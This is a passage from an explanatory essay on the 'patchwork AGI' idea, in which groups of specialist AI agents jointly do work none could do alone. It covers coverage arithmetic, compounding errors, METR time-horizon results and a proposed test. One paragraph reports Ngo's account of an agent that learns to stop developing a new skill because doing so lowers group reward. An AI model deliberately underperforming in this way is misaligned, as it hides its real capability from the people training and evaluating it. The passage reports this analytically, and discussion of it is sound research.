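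### A patchwork of specialists

Tomašev and colleagues instead have agents cover for each other's missing skills. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from those documents, and a fourth runs code to analyze trends. The first agent then combines the results.

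The group in this example succeeds without debate, because its members have different tools and one of them assigns the work sensibly. A single agent with the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code might manage the report by itself. Tomašev and colleagues think that groups will often be the better choice anyway, because cheap specialists can do most jobs without an expensive general model. That argument is about cost, and it could be right even if groups are no more intelligent than their best member.

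A patchwork of agents is appealing because together they can cover more kinds of task than any one of them can. If each of five agents can do half of all kinds of task, and their gaps are unrelated, then about 97% of the kinds can be done by at least one agent. Weaknesses that all five share would lower that figure, just as shared errors make a vote less reliable. The group also needs some way of knowing which agent to trust with which task. And work that passes through many agents can go wrong at each step. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

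Training the group as a whole is also difficult. Ngo describes how an agent that starts to learn a new skill can disrupt the others, which lowers everyone's reward, so the agent learns to stop trying.

A patchwork could include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical tasks. The agents could then get around the limits of their text by paying someone to taste the sugar water.

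The paper is about preparing for this possibility, and concerns a future network of agents more than anything that exists today. Part of its case is that individual models have uneven abilities. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organization METR, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. That is about as far as METR's tests can measure. Individual models have therefore been closing some of the gaps that a group was supposed to fill, though this doesn't refute the patchwork idea, because stronger models also make stronger groups.

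Tomašev and colleagues also propose that a network of agents would count as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. Debating groups could take the same test, provided that the single copy they were compared with had the same tools and as much time to think as the group. Du and colleagues' groups sometimes corrected an error that every copy had started with, but those cases would have to pass this test too.
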